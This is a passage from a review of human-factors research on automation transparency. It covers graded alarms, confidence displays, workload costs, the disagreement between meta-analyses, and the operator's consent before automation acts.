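When participants in the same line of research could not check the alarms, they responded to about 70 per cent of two-stage alarms. With graded alarms, they responded to 99 per cent of red alarms and 31 per cent of yellow warnings. They ignored more alerts in total with the graded alarms, but mostly ones that were probably false.

The advantage of graded alarms depends on how easy it is to check the raw data. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that graded alarms had no benefit over two-stage alarms once they made the raw data harder to reach. This may be surprising, since guidance on where to look should help most when looking is hard.

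### Confidence figures that people barely use

In other experiments, people gained nothing from more detailed information about how certain an aid was. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed participants images made of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. The split was 52 per cent to 48, and people working alone were right about 84 per cent of the time. An aid that was right 93 per cent of the time gave its answer before each image appeared.

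In the first experiment, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second experiment, different participants saw only the colour. The aid raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 with the numbers and by 0.55 without them, a negligible difference. A third experiment repeated the first but awarded points for right answers, and the gain was 0.58.

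The way the researchers generated the ratings implies that a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while a rating of 0.3 meant odds of only about 2.5 to 1. Roughly two-thirds of the aid's errors would fall among the 14 per cent of cases rated below 0.5. Someone who judged only those cases themselves and accepted the aid's answer in the rest would have been right between 95 and 96 per cent of the time. Participants with the aid were right about 90 per cent of the time, less often than if they had always accepted its answer.

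People may not have known what 2.14 meant, so Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, expressed the aid's certainty in other ways, including a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating and words. Performance was similar in every format, so a clearer number does not seem to be enough to make people defer to an aid when they should.

*Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites several other studies that found benefits, including one of a memory aid that helped people more when it showed how uncertain it was. But even where a stated probability helps, people may not make full use of it. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes a display of the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. With the most accurate version, the squared error of people's judgements was 41 per cent lower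 than without the tool. Yet the chances they gave matched the actual frequency of hazards much less closely than the tool's did.

When people respond to a confidence figure, they may agree more readily with the automation without judging more accurately. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss asked 41 students to find hidden targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then reported a target with a confidence of 75, 50 or 25 per cent, and these figures were accurate. With the clearer images, students reported a target in 77, 52 and 34 per cent of cases respectively.

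Spain and Bliss treat this close match as a sign of well-judged trust, but it also led to mistakes. When there was no target, students with the clearer images wrongly reported one 63 per cent of the time at the aid's highest confidence, compared with 36 per cent without the aid. Their average results imply that they were right in about 70 per cent of the highest-confidence cases, but they would have been right in 75 per cent by accepting every report from the aid.

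The students also interpreted the same confidence figure differently depending on the aid's reputation. Spain and Bliss told some of them that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although both were equally accurate. With blurred images and a stated confidence of 75 per cent, students reported a target in 20.3 of 24 cases with the "advanced" aid and 17.8 with the "obsolete" one.

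### Confidence together with the aid's reasoning

Users can use an aid's confidence to choose which cases to check and its reasoning to decide what to check in them, so showing both might work best. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 students on the uncrewed-vehicle task described earlier. Each student had 200 missions, 25 seconds for each decision and an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time.

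Every student completed 100 missions with a sparse display, which showed how the aid weighted travel time, fuel use and discoverability. They completed another 100 with a fuller display, which added charts showing how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores. Sixty-seven students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" in each recommendation, and the other 64 did not. During training, the first group learned that these phrases meant 90 and 60 per cent. The aid used each phrase on half the missions, so its accuracy matched that in the invented example of 100 cases.

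The researchers expected low confidence to send students to the charts at the moments when the charts were most useful. If so, the fuller display should have helped more when students also saw the aid's confidence. It did not:

| Display | Confidence shown | Hits | Correct rejections | Time for a correct decision | Rated workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | No | 85 per cent | 72 per cent | 11.9 seconds | 4.6 |
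| Sparse | Yes | 87 per cent | 72 per cent | 11.4 seconds | 4.5 |
| Fuller | No | 91 per cent | 73 per cent | 10.7 seconds | 4.3 |
| Fuller | Yes | 91 per cent | 73 per cent | 10.7 seconds | 4.2 |

The fuller display made students faster, lowered their workload and led them to accept more correct advice. As in several earlier experiments with this task, it did not help them reject more wrong advice. Confidence information had no significant overall effect on any measure. The only hint of an interaction (p = 0.05) was that the fuller display improved hits slightly less when students also saw the aid's confidence, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped.

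Students had not ignored the confidence information, however. Among those who received it, behaviour differed between the two kinds of mission:

| Aid's stated confidence | Hits | Correct rejections | Time for a correct decision | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91 per cent | 64 per cent | 10.3 seconds | 1.80 |
| Somewhat confident | 87 per cent | 74 per cent | 12.0 seconds | 1.87 |

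When the aid was only somewhat confident, students took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. The fuller display did not alter this pattern.

The effects on correct rejections largely cancelled out. In every 100 missions, the aid gave wrong advice 20 times when somewhat confident and 5 times when highly confident. At the rates in the table, students who were shown its confidence caught about 18 of these 25 errors (15 of the 20 and 3 of the 5), and so did students who were not.

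The task left little room for improvement. In 20 practice missions without the aid, students chose the right vehicle 82 to 84 per cent of the time, so they were already more accurate than the aid. If they had accepted all the advice in which the aid was highly confident and decided the other missions alone, they would have been right about 86 or 87 per cent of the time. With the fuller display they reached about 87 per cent whether or not they saw the aid's confidence. With the sparse display they reached only 82 or 83 per cent, so seeing the aid's confidence could have helped. But they still rejected about one in ten of the correct recommendations in which the aid was highly confident.

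The confidence ratings were also artificial. The researchers assigned the two phrases to missions at random, separately for right and wrong recommendations. "Somewhat confident" was therefore not tied to a harder mission or doubtful data, as it probably would be in a working system, where an operator who looked for the source of the doubt might find it.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that showing the automation's confidence may be more useful to people who have other work to do, as the participants in the alarm experiments did. Students with only one task had time to examine every recommendation. The researchers also wonder about the effect of making low confidence rare. It appeared on every second mission in their experiment, but a warning that appears once a week might attract much more attention.

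### The conditions in which automation errs

Some aids have context-dependent reliability. Suppose that the route planner from the first table errs mostly in fog:

| Weather | Cases | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 784 (98 per cent) | 16 |
| Fog | 200 | 116 (58 per cent) | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90 per cent) | 100 |

Operators who know only that the planner is 90 per cent reliable have no reason to check one route more carefully than another. Knowing about the fog lets them check 200 routes that contain 84 of the 100 errors. If they have learned, for example, that fog makes the planner misjudge distances, they may also know what to check.

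Unlike a confidence figure, this knowledge does not depend on the planner registering that its sensors are working badly, because operators can see the fog for themselves. But someone must first have found out that fog causes errors, and operators must recognize the condition and remember what it implies. A display can help operators do this by showing the expected reliability in the current conditions, much as the scheduling aid described earlier coloured its sources of information according to their quality.

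People may still fail to act on such a display. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which participants looked for potholes with a drone and could either inspect the road themselves or leave it to the drone. When the simulated weather turned bad, the screen became hard to see through, the sound changed, and an indicator showed a large drop in the drone's reliability. Participants would then have done better by inspecting the road themselves, but those who had only the indicator kept using the automatic inspection about as much as before.

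Other participants also received prompts when they seemed to rely on the drone too much. In bad weather, every group with prompts had better average sensitivity than the group without them, and the difference was statistically significant for the verbal prompt. Differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. An indicator that is always on the screen may be easy to overlook even when it changes sharply, while a prompt at the moment of decision is harder to miss. But designers can build such prompts only if they know in which conditions the automation does worse than a person.

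### Errors that arrive marked as certain

Automation usually calculates its confidence from the same data as its advice, so a failure it cannot detect leaves its confidence high. In the robotic-arm experiment, for example, an autopilot that received the wrong coordinates could have followed its path perfectly. If it had displayed its confidence in reaching the target, the figure might have been close to 100 per cent as the arm approached the table. Similarly, an uncrewed-vehicle aid that misses a traffic jam will not lower its confidence as a result. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that confidence information can mislead people when the automation lacks or has missed a relevant fact.

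An invented example shows how a display can reduce errors overall and still make these failures worse. Suppose that an aid gives wrong advice in 100 of 10,000 cases. It marks 1,000 cases as low confidence, and 90 of the errors are among them. Without the marks, operators check moderately throughout and catch half of all errors. With the marks, they catch 90 per cent of the errors in low-confidence cases and 10 per cent of the rest. Now suppose that a damaged sensor causes 20 further errors that the aid cannot detect:

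| Type of error | Number | Caught without marks | Caught with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as low confidence | 90 | 45 | 81 |
| Marked as high confidence | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Caused by the damaged sensor, and marked as high confidence | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 120 | 60 | 84 |

The marks raise the number of errors caught from 60 to 84, but operators now miss 18 of the 20 errors that the damaged sensor caused, up from 10. Whether the marks are worth having depends on which errors do the most harm. Many systems keep a human operator because their designers cannot foresee every fault. A confidence display may increase the failure-recovery penalty for those unforeseen faults.

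How much operators relax when the aid is highly confident therefore matters. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students rejected 64 per cent of wrong advice when the aid was highly confident and 74 per cent when it was somewhat confident, but these students expected errors. Operators might relax much more after a long run of correct advice, and none of these experiments measured how they respond when the first failure then arrives with high confidence.

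Engineers can at least make sure that an automated system's stated confidence matches its past results. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on monitoring vibration in industrial machines, proposes that people review a sample of cases from each alarm grade while the system is running. Designers then attach the measured probability of a fault to that grade, after correcting for the reviewers' mistakes. The paper contrasts this with standards for the process industries, which have designers assign priorities in advance according to urgency and consequences. Reviewing cases this way would reveal a system that was routinely overconfident.

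This method works less well for a new fault, which is absent from earlier samples and rare in later ones. In the invented example, the 9,020 high-confidence cases, including the extra ones from the damaged sensor, contain 30 errors. A random check of 180 of these cases would find fewer than one error on average. An independent source, such as the camera views in the robotic-arm task, is more likely to expose the fault, provided that the operator still looks at that source when the aid's confidence is high.

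## What transparency costs in workload, time and attention

A fuller display can add to operators' workload or reduce it, depending partly on how often they would check the automation without it. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes 10 seconds unaided and 3 seconds with a display of the automation's reasoning. An operator who already checks every recommendation would save 7 seconds on each. An operator who checks only one in ten spends an average of 1 second per recommendation, so reading the display every time would add 2 seconds to each. In this example, always reading the display saves time only for operators who would otherwise check more than 30 per cent of recommendations.

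Most experiments on transparency require participants to respond to every recommendation, so a display is likely to seem to add little work. Operators who have largely stopped checking are the most likely to recover poorly from failures, and for them reading the same display would be new work.

### Four measures of cost

Researchers measure the cost in several ways, and each can miss something:

| Measure | What a rise suggests | What it can miss |
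|---|---|---|
| Rated workload | The task feels more demanding | Extra time that does not feel like effort |
| Decision time | People have more to read or think about | Effort by people who work harder to keep the same pace |
| Eye fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) | People look at the display more, or find it harder to interpret | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Performance on other tasks | The display does not take attention from them | Costs small enough for people to absorb with spare capacity |

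A display can worsen one of these measures without worsening another. In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

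More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and what it planned to do. Complex traffic also slowed them and raised their workload at every level of transparency, though with the fuller displays they still understood the system's reasoning.

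The extra time matters more in some jobs than in others. A navigator supervising one ship on the open sea may have minutes to spare. If each ship's reasoning took 5 extra seconds to read, someone on shore supervising ten ships would need 50 more seconds to check them all. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful with such displays when time is critical.

The displays had also been closely tailored to their users. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation, describes observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five. A panel added to an existing system without similar work might well increase workload.

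### When people judge every recommendation

Some displays make supervising automation easier. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, asked 22 students to work with two automated assistants, one that recommended uncrewed vehicles for missions and one that kept a vessel on its planned path. With fuller displays, average rated workload fell from 42.1 to 36.4 out of 100, and accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 per cent. In a separate experiment with 12 students, supervising two assistants at once instead of one at a time raised workload by 8.5 points, although the number of tasks stayed the same. The reduction from fuller displays was about two-thirds the size of this increase, although the two figures come from different people.

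Part of the saving came from displays that did some of the students' work. Students always had the formulas for scoring the vehicles, but the fuller display also showed the calculation. For the vessel, the sparser display only flagged abnormal values, while the fuller one also analysed them to help with diagnosis. The fuller displays therefore raised the degree of automation as well as the transparency, so the experiment did not measure how much transparency alone would save.

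Other vehicle tasks have produced similar results. In the confidence experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display made students faster and lowered their workload. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues report that more transparency did not increase workload or response time. Operators also responded faster to faults and hazards in some experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed.

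However, a study that finds no significant increase in workload may simply be too small to detect one. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested three displays of the robotic mule that carries soldiers' supplies, with 15 students in each group:

| Display | Rated workload |
|---|---|
| Current status | 38.1 |
| Adds the hazards and advantages of nearby areas | 37.2 |
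| Adds projections and uncertainty | 41.4 |

The differences were not significant, but individual ratings varied widely. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 16 for the fullest display compared with the sparsest. The students did not clearly gain awareness either. The groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on four questions that all of them could answer from their displays. The students only had to watch the mule and answer questions about it, whereas a soldier on patrol would also have to watch for threats.

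A shorter deadline is another way to test whether a display takes up too much time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose between uncrewed vehicles. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. The more transparent display improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. Students in the confidence experiment typically needed about 11 seconds for a correct decision, so a 12-second limit leaves little time to examine anything unusual.

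### When people have other work to do

The costs are clearest when people are doing several tasks at once. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) built a fishing game that imitated the work of a US Navy patrol crew. Forty-five participants directed two drones by voice while three others reported on the size, pattern and movement of the fish. When a drone could not drop its line, the least transparent version displayed only "Error", while the most transparent version gave the reason, which was that the drone had run out of the right bait.

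Workload rose with transparency until participants were overwhelmed, and neither their fishing nor their situation awareness improved. The better error messages should save participants from working out the cause of an error themselves, but the fuller versions also added details to the transcript of the drones' messages, such as where each message came from. Participants had to take in these details while giving orders, so the added reading may have outweighed the effort saved.

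Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found a similar drawback among 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did four simulated tasks at once, and automation could take over some of the work when a computer model estimated that their workload required it. The display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in some sessions but not others.

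The transparent display raised workload, measured with ratings, performance and physical signs such as heart activity and pupil size. The effect was large (p = 0.002), and the aviators became worse at multitasking and at monitoring the simulated system. They also scanned the screen differently, but their comprehension of the situation and ability to anticipate were better without the extra information.

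This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a display restores awareness with few drawbacks. But it comes from only 24 people using one display, and the study was designed to measure workload, awareness and trust rather than recovery from failures. The drawbacks also depended on how the automation took over. Overall results were worst when the display was transparent and the automation switched itself on without asking.

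Extra information does not always overload people who have other work. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, RoboLeader's reasons did not significantly raise workload. One likely explanation is that RoboLeader gave a short reason with each recommendation and waited for an answer, so participants did not have to track a panel that changed while they worked.

Even when a display does not add to workload, it may not protect people from the effects of a second task. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency has not offset the accuracy people lose when they do another task at the same time.

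### Letting operators choose what to see

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the extra information by default and showing it on request or only in certain phases of a flight. Showing it on request could mean that operators read it only when they want help, and they might study it more carefully than a chart that is always on the screen.

The 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea with the uncrewed-vehicle task and an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. Students worked with a sparse display, a fuller display that showed how the aid had calculated its scores, or a version that let them choose between the two for each mission. Requesting the fuller display caused no delay and added little clutter, but students used it on fewer than half of the missions:

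| Use of the fuller display when students could choose | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missions | 39 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who chose it on some missions | 57 of 73 | 55 of 88 |
| Students who chose it on every mission | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

Giving students a choice did not improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong in either experiment. With a choice, they accepted more right advice than with the sparse display, but they did not reject significantly more wrong advice. In the first experiment, they rated their workload higher after the missions with a choice than after those without, even though there were half as many missions with a choice. In the second, which measured workload after every mission, the differences in workload between the three versions fell just short of significance.

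The second experiment was a weak test of whether choice reduces the burden of transparency, because the fuller display did not slow students down. They made correct decisions faster when they always had it than when they always had the sparse one. Decision times did not differ between the versions in the first 50 missions, but students with the fuller display were faster in the last 50, so a trial with new users could miss time savings that come with practice. Choice may be more useful where the display slows people down or distracts them, as it did with the aviators in Vogl and colleagues' study, but neither experiment created those conditions.

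The students' choices also reveal a problem for recovery from failures. In the first experiment, they asked for the fuller display mostly on missions they had rated as more difficult (an average of 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the rest). But the stakes made little difference. They asked for it 40 per cent of the time when a wrong decision would cost them more of their bonus and 37 per cent when it would cost them less. They also had to choose before they saw the aid's advice, so a suspicious recommendation could not prompt them to look.

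The second experiment removed that restriction and let students request the fuller display at any time during a mission. But operators have to suspect they need more information before they request it, and a first failure may come in a case that looks easy, when nothing prompts them to ask.

### Letting the automation choose

Automation could instead decide how much to show based on its estimate of the operator's state. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, developed such a system for simulated missions in which participants searched 15 buildings. Before each search, a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time reported whether gunmen were inside and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but participants who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds.

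The sparsest display gave only the robot's report and recommendation. A fuller one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed. The fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could examine for themselves.

Akash and colleagues used data from 196 online participants to build a statistical model in which each person has either high or low trust and either high or low workload at any moment. The model estimates trust from whether people follow the advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. In later missions, a program updated these estimates as participants worked and chose the display with the best expected result, based on both correct decisions and quick responses. The researchers could change the weight of each.

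When both goals had equal weight, the program never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. The rules of the task make this plausible. Gunmen were in half the buildings, so someone who always followed the robot would spend an average of 8 seconds on each search, and someone who always knew whether a gunman was inside would spend 5. The images could therefore save a person who trusted the robot an average of at most 3 seconds per building, minus the time spent examining them. The program used the images only when the researchers gave a second lost through a wrong decision about 10 or 19 times the weight of a second spent responding. Even then, it showed them mainly when it estimated that trust was very high.

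In tests with 197 further participants, people who always saw the thermal images made the best decisions but responded slowly. The adaptive versions fell between the fullest and sparsest displays on both measures, so designers could use the weights to choose a compromise between decision quality and speed. Picking a display at random for each building would probably also produce results between the extremes. Akash and colleagues did not test this, so their results do not show how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

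Slow responses are also a doubtful sign of high workload. The ship navigators took longer to understand the system when they saw its reasoning, but their workload did not rise. A program that relied on response time could misclassify careful reading as overload and remove information the operator was using.

One advantage of adaptive transparency over letting operators choose is that it can show more to people who trust the automation too much to ask. But these people are harder to identify when the automation is highly reliable. If it is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, a careful operator will accept nearly all its advice, and so will one who never checks. The adaptive system would need other evidence, such as where the operator looks, to tell them apart.

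### Comparing the cost with the work saved

To find out whether a display takes less effort to use than the automation saves, researchers need to compare manual work, automation with a sparse display, and automation with a fuller display on the same task.

Most of these experiments had no manual condition. The studies of ship navigation, the robotic mule, the two assistants, the fishing drones, the Army aviators and the building searches all compared versions of an automated system with one another. The students in the 2025 experiments practised 20 missions without an aid, but the researchers did not compare workload during practice with workload in the later missions.

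The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which tested students with and without recommendations, comes closer. Recommendations made students faster and more accurate, but the researchers do not list lower workload as a benefit. Students had to compare the vehicles and make a choice even with advice, so automation could save them only part of the work.

In air traffic control experiments by Trapsilawati and colleagues, an aid nearly halved workload compared with manual control. If manual control had a workload rating of 70, a display would have to add more than 32 points to cancel that saving. Automation that takes over much of the work can therefore leave room for a fairly demanding display, although a saving measured in one task may not hold in another.

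Average workload is also not enough for this comparison, because operators cannot save effort during quiet periods to use when the automation fails. They may then have to understand the fault, take over the task and keep up with everything else within seconds. A study with a manual condition should measure workload and response time at the failure as well as in routine work, because a display that adds little workload on average could still take too long to read during a failure.

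## What the reviews and meta-analyses conclude

Systematic reviews of transparency experiments gather every study that meets stated criteria and describe the results, and meta-analyses also average the effect sizes. The largest systematic review described here is favourable to transparency, but two meta-analyses from 2023 differ on whether it improves performance on average.

### Results by type of work

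For their systematic review, van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2000 and early January 2021. Of 1,575 articles, 17 met their criteria, which included a safety-critical setting and a comparison of more with less transparency. They grouped these studies by what participants had to do:

| Participants' job | Studies | Effect of transparency on workload | Effect on performance |
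|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the automation's proposals | 6 | No change found | Better judgements in three studies, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the automation and step in | 5 | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment |
| Only monitor the automation | 6 | Mixed | Hardly measured |

The results were most consistent for proposals. People with more transparent displays judged proposals more accurately in three studies and less accurately in none. Response times fell in two studies, rose in one and did not change in another. In one study, airline pilots with a fuller display checked the proposed plans less, which could mean that they worked more efficiently or that they had become complacent.

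The review ended before much of the work on uncrewed vehicles was published. In the later experiments, with 193 and 131 participants, fuller displays helped people accept correct advice but did not significantly help them reject incorrect advice. The review's favourable result for proposals therefore looks stronger for routine work than for catching errors.

The three favourable studies of supervision came from only two research teams. Skraaning and Jamieson studied nuclear crews, and another group published two papers on uncrewed aircraft. In the third nuclear experiment, where automation carried out whole procedures, crews with the fuller displays detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from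 the plant.

There is the least evidence about people who only monitor automation, although their job is the closest to that of an operator whose automation rarely needs help. Few studies could measure these participants' performance because they had nothing to do but watch. The only study of this group that measured performance, workload and situation awareness together found no differences.

Only two of the 17 studies found higher workload with more transparency. In one, people looked longer at each point on the robotic mule's display. In the other, people supervising a robot rated their workload higher, mainly because they reported more physical demand. The researchers thought they might have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

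Four of the 17 studies used experts, but in two of those, both on self-driving vehicles, the experts were ordinary car drivers. Of the other two, one used licensed nuclear operators and one used airline pilots. Twelve studies used non-experts, and one did not report who took part. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

Small samples are a particular problem for a review that records each result as an improvement, a decline or no effect. If a display improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations and each experiment has two groups of 30 people, only about one experiment in five would find a significant improvement. A reader who counted results would conclude that the display usually does nothing. The findings on workload have the same weakness. Averaging the effects would have reduced this problem, but van de Merwe and colleagues could not do so because some studies reported almost no statistics.

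### Large average benefits, with less in failures

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, did average the effects. Pharmer and colleagues summarize the results as a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed, better situation awareness and greater dependence on the automation. Dependence is how often people use or follow automation when it is available. Short's thesis gives the following figures:

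| Measure | Overall effect | Routine tasks | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |

Short does not name the type of effect size. Some of the figures are larger than 1, so they cannot be correlations. They are probably standardized mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. If so, and if scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with transparency makes fewer errors than a randomly chosen person without it about 76 per cent of the time in routine tasks and 62 per cent of the time in failure recovery. With no benefit, both figures would be 50 per cent.

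These results support Wickens's view that transparency helps during failures without harming routine work. But on average across studies, transparency reduced errors more than twice as much in routine tasks as in failure recovery. In his air traffic control data, by contrast, the display improved routine performance slightly and performance at the first failure a great deal.

The figures for dependence are harder to interpret because, in failure recovery, dependence rose sharply while errors fell. If a failure means that the automation gives wrong advice, people who depend on it more should make more errors.

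One possible explanation is that the two figures come from largely different experiments. If each overall effect is a weighted average of the routine and failure results, the failure results account for only about 5 per cent of the weight for errors but about a third for dependence. The rise in dependence may therefore come mostly from experiments that contributed nothing to the result on errors. The same calculation suggests that the estimated reduction in errors during failures is based on very little data.

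Another possibility is that "failure" covers several kinds of event. If a machine breaks but the aid still works, people who depend more on the aid would cope better. Some studies might also have measured dependence after the automation had recovered, when following it again would be sensible. Short contrasts routine tasks with "failure recovery, when automation fails" but does not define failure further or give the number of studies behind each figure.

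### An average that might be zero

Rajabiyazdi reached a more sceptical conclusion in her University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (2023). She describes the method in her talk *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023). She included only randomized experiments that disclosed information about the automation, and found 46. She separated those that added one type of information, such as the automation's status, from those that added two or more.

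Thirty of the 46 experiments measured task performance, but the pooled result in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* covers only ten. She writes that one cannot conclude from these ten that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. The average effect could still be positive, but the data were also compatible with an average of zero.

Rajabiyazdi also looked for conditions in which transparency helps or harms, splitting the ten studies by the number of tasks participants had to do (groups of two, two and six) and by the skill required (groups of one, eight and one). These groups are too small to show much about when transparency works.

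### Why the two meta-analyses disagree

Part of the difference comes from the number of studies. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 in the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, about eight times as many as in her own pooled result.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations on average, but that its true effect varies from one system to another with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each experiment also has a standard error of 0.35. The typical results would then be:

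| Experiments pooled | Average effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.83 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.55 |

Researchers with ten experiments could not rule out an average of zero, while those with 80 could, although both were studying the same effect.

The number of studies is probably not the whole explanation. If the true average were about 1, as Sargent and colleagues estimate for errors, ten experiments with the same variation would typically give an interval from about 0.6 to 1.4, well above zero. Rajabiyazdi's ten experiments must therefore have had a much smaller average effect or varied far more than in this example.

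A smaller average would be unsurprising, because the two meta-analyses defined transparency differently. According to Pharmer and colleagues, Sargent and colleagues included displays of raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works. Rajabiyazdi counted only displays that gave information about the automation itself, which might exclude the vertical display in air traffic control because it mainly shows where the aircraft are. Such displays may produce some of the largest gains, since they save people from working out facts for themselves. Adding one type of information to an already informative display is likely to help less.

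The measures also differed. Sargent and colleagues reported errors separately from speed, while Rajabiyazdi's pooled result covers task performance in general. If that category includes both accuracy and response time, a display that makes people more accurate but slower could appear to have little effect. This could matter because Van de Merwe and colleagues found that results for speed went in both directions.

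Both averages may also be too high. Researchers are more likely to publish significant results, and those who publish a weak result often leave out the statistics that a meta-analysis needs. Rajabiyazdi lists incomplete and selective reporting among the limitations of her analysis. When she gave her talk, she had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the studies.

The disagreement also follows an older dispute. Wickens, who proposed that transparency is a free lunch, is a co-author of the favourable meta-analysis. Rajabiyazdi names Jamieson, one of the critics of the lumberjack effect, among her mentors. These connections do not discredit either result, but researchers with different expectations may reasonably differ on which studies to include and how to compare them. An independent team could test how much those choices matter by applying both sets of rules to the same experiments.

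### From an average to a particular system

A designer needs to know what transparency will do in one new system. Rajabiyazdi addresses this with a prediction interval, which gives a plausible range for the effect in the next comparable system, rather than for the average effect as a confidence interval does.

In the invented example, the prediction interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.6 even with 80 experiments. The average benefit is well established, but the display would harm performance in about a quarter of systems. More experiments would make the average more precise but would not reduce how much the effect varies between systems.

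Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, which Wickens co-wrote, describes improvement as common but not guaranteed. In its experiment, explaining why an aid had picked out a suspicious ship made little difference. The two positions may be closer than they appear, because both are consistent with a benefit that is positive on average but varies a great deal between systems.

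The variation is a reason to test each display with its intended users. It also limits what anyone can conclude from a single success, such as the vertical display in air traffic control.

### The missing first failures

Averages are even less informative about first failures. Most experiments on transparency use repeated errors, so a meta-analysis that counts these as failures will mostly measure how people handle errors they expect.

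The usual method of averaging also gives little weight to experiments on surprise failures, because it favours precise results. Suppose one experiment tests 24 controllers in each group on a single failure, and 60 per cent succeed without a display and 80 per cent with it. Another tests 96 students in each group and scores each student over many errors. If researchers weight the two by precision alone, the experiment with students counts about six times as much. Random-effects methods, which allow the true effect to vary between studies, narrow this gap, but they do not correct for the difference between students who expect errors and controllers who don't.

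The difference between −1.02 in routine tasks and −0.44 in failure recovery may have other causes too. The two figures probably come from experiments with different tasks, displays and participants, so comparing them does not show how one display performs in both situations.

The two figures also can't show how much transparency reduces the failure-recovery penalty, because neither comes from comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. Subtracting the benefit of transparency from the penalty in Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis would be meaningless unless both were measured on the same scale and for the same kind of failure.

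If researchers shared data from each trial, not just group averages, they could pool participants' responses to their first wrong recommendation across experiments. Hundreds of participants have already done versions of the uncrewed-vehicle task, so a pooled sample could detect moderate benefits that a single experiment would miss. However, most of these participants knew to expect errors.

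## Requiring the operator's consent before automation acts

Displays of the automation's reasoning or confidence help only operators who look at them. Another remedy, management by consent, requires the operator's approval before the automation acts. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator intervenes.

### Two rungs on a ladder of ten

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed what later researchers call levels of automation. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, give a version with ten levels, which this table groups:

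| Level | What the automation does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Everything |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the operator approves | Consents or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time | May veto it before then |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the operator always, on request, or when it decides to | Deals with the result |
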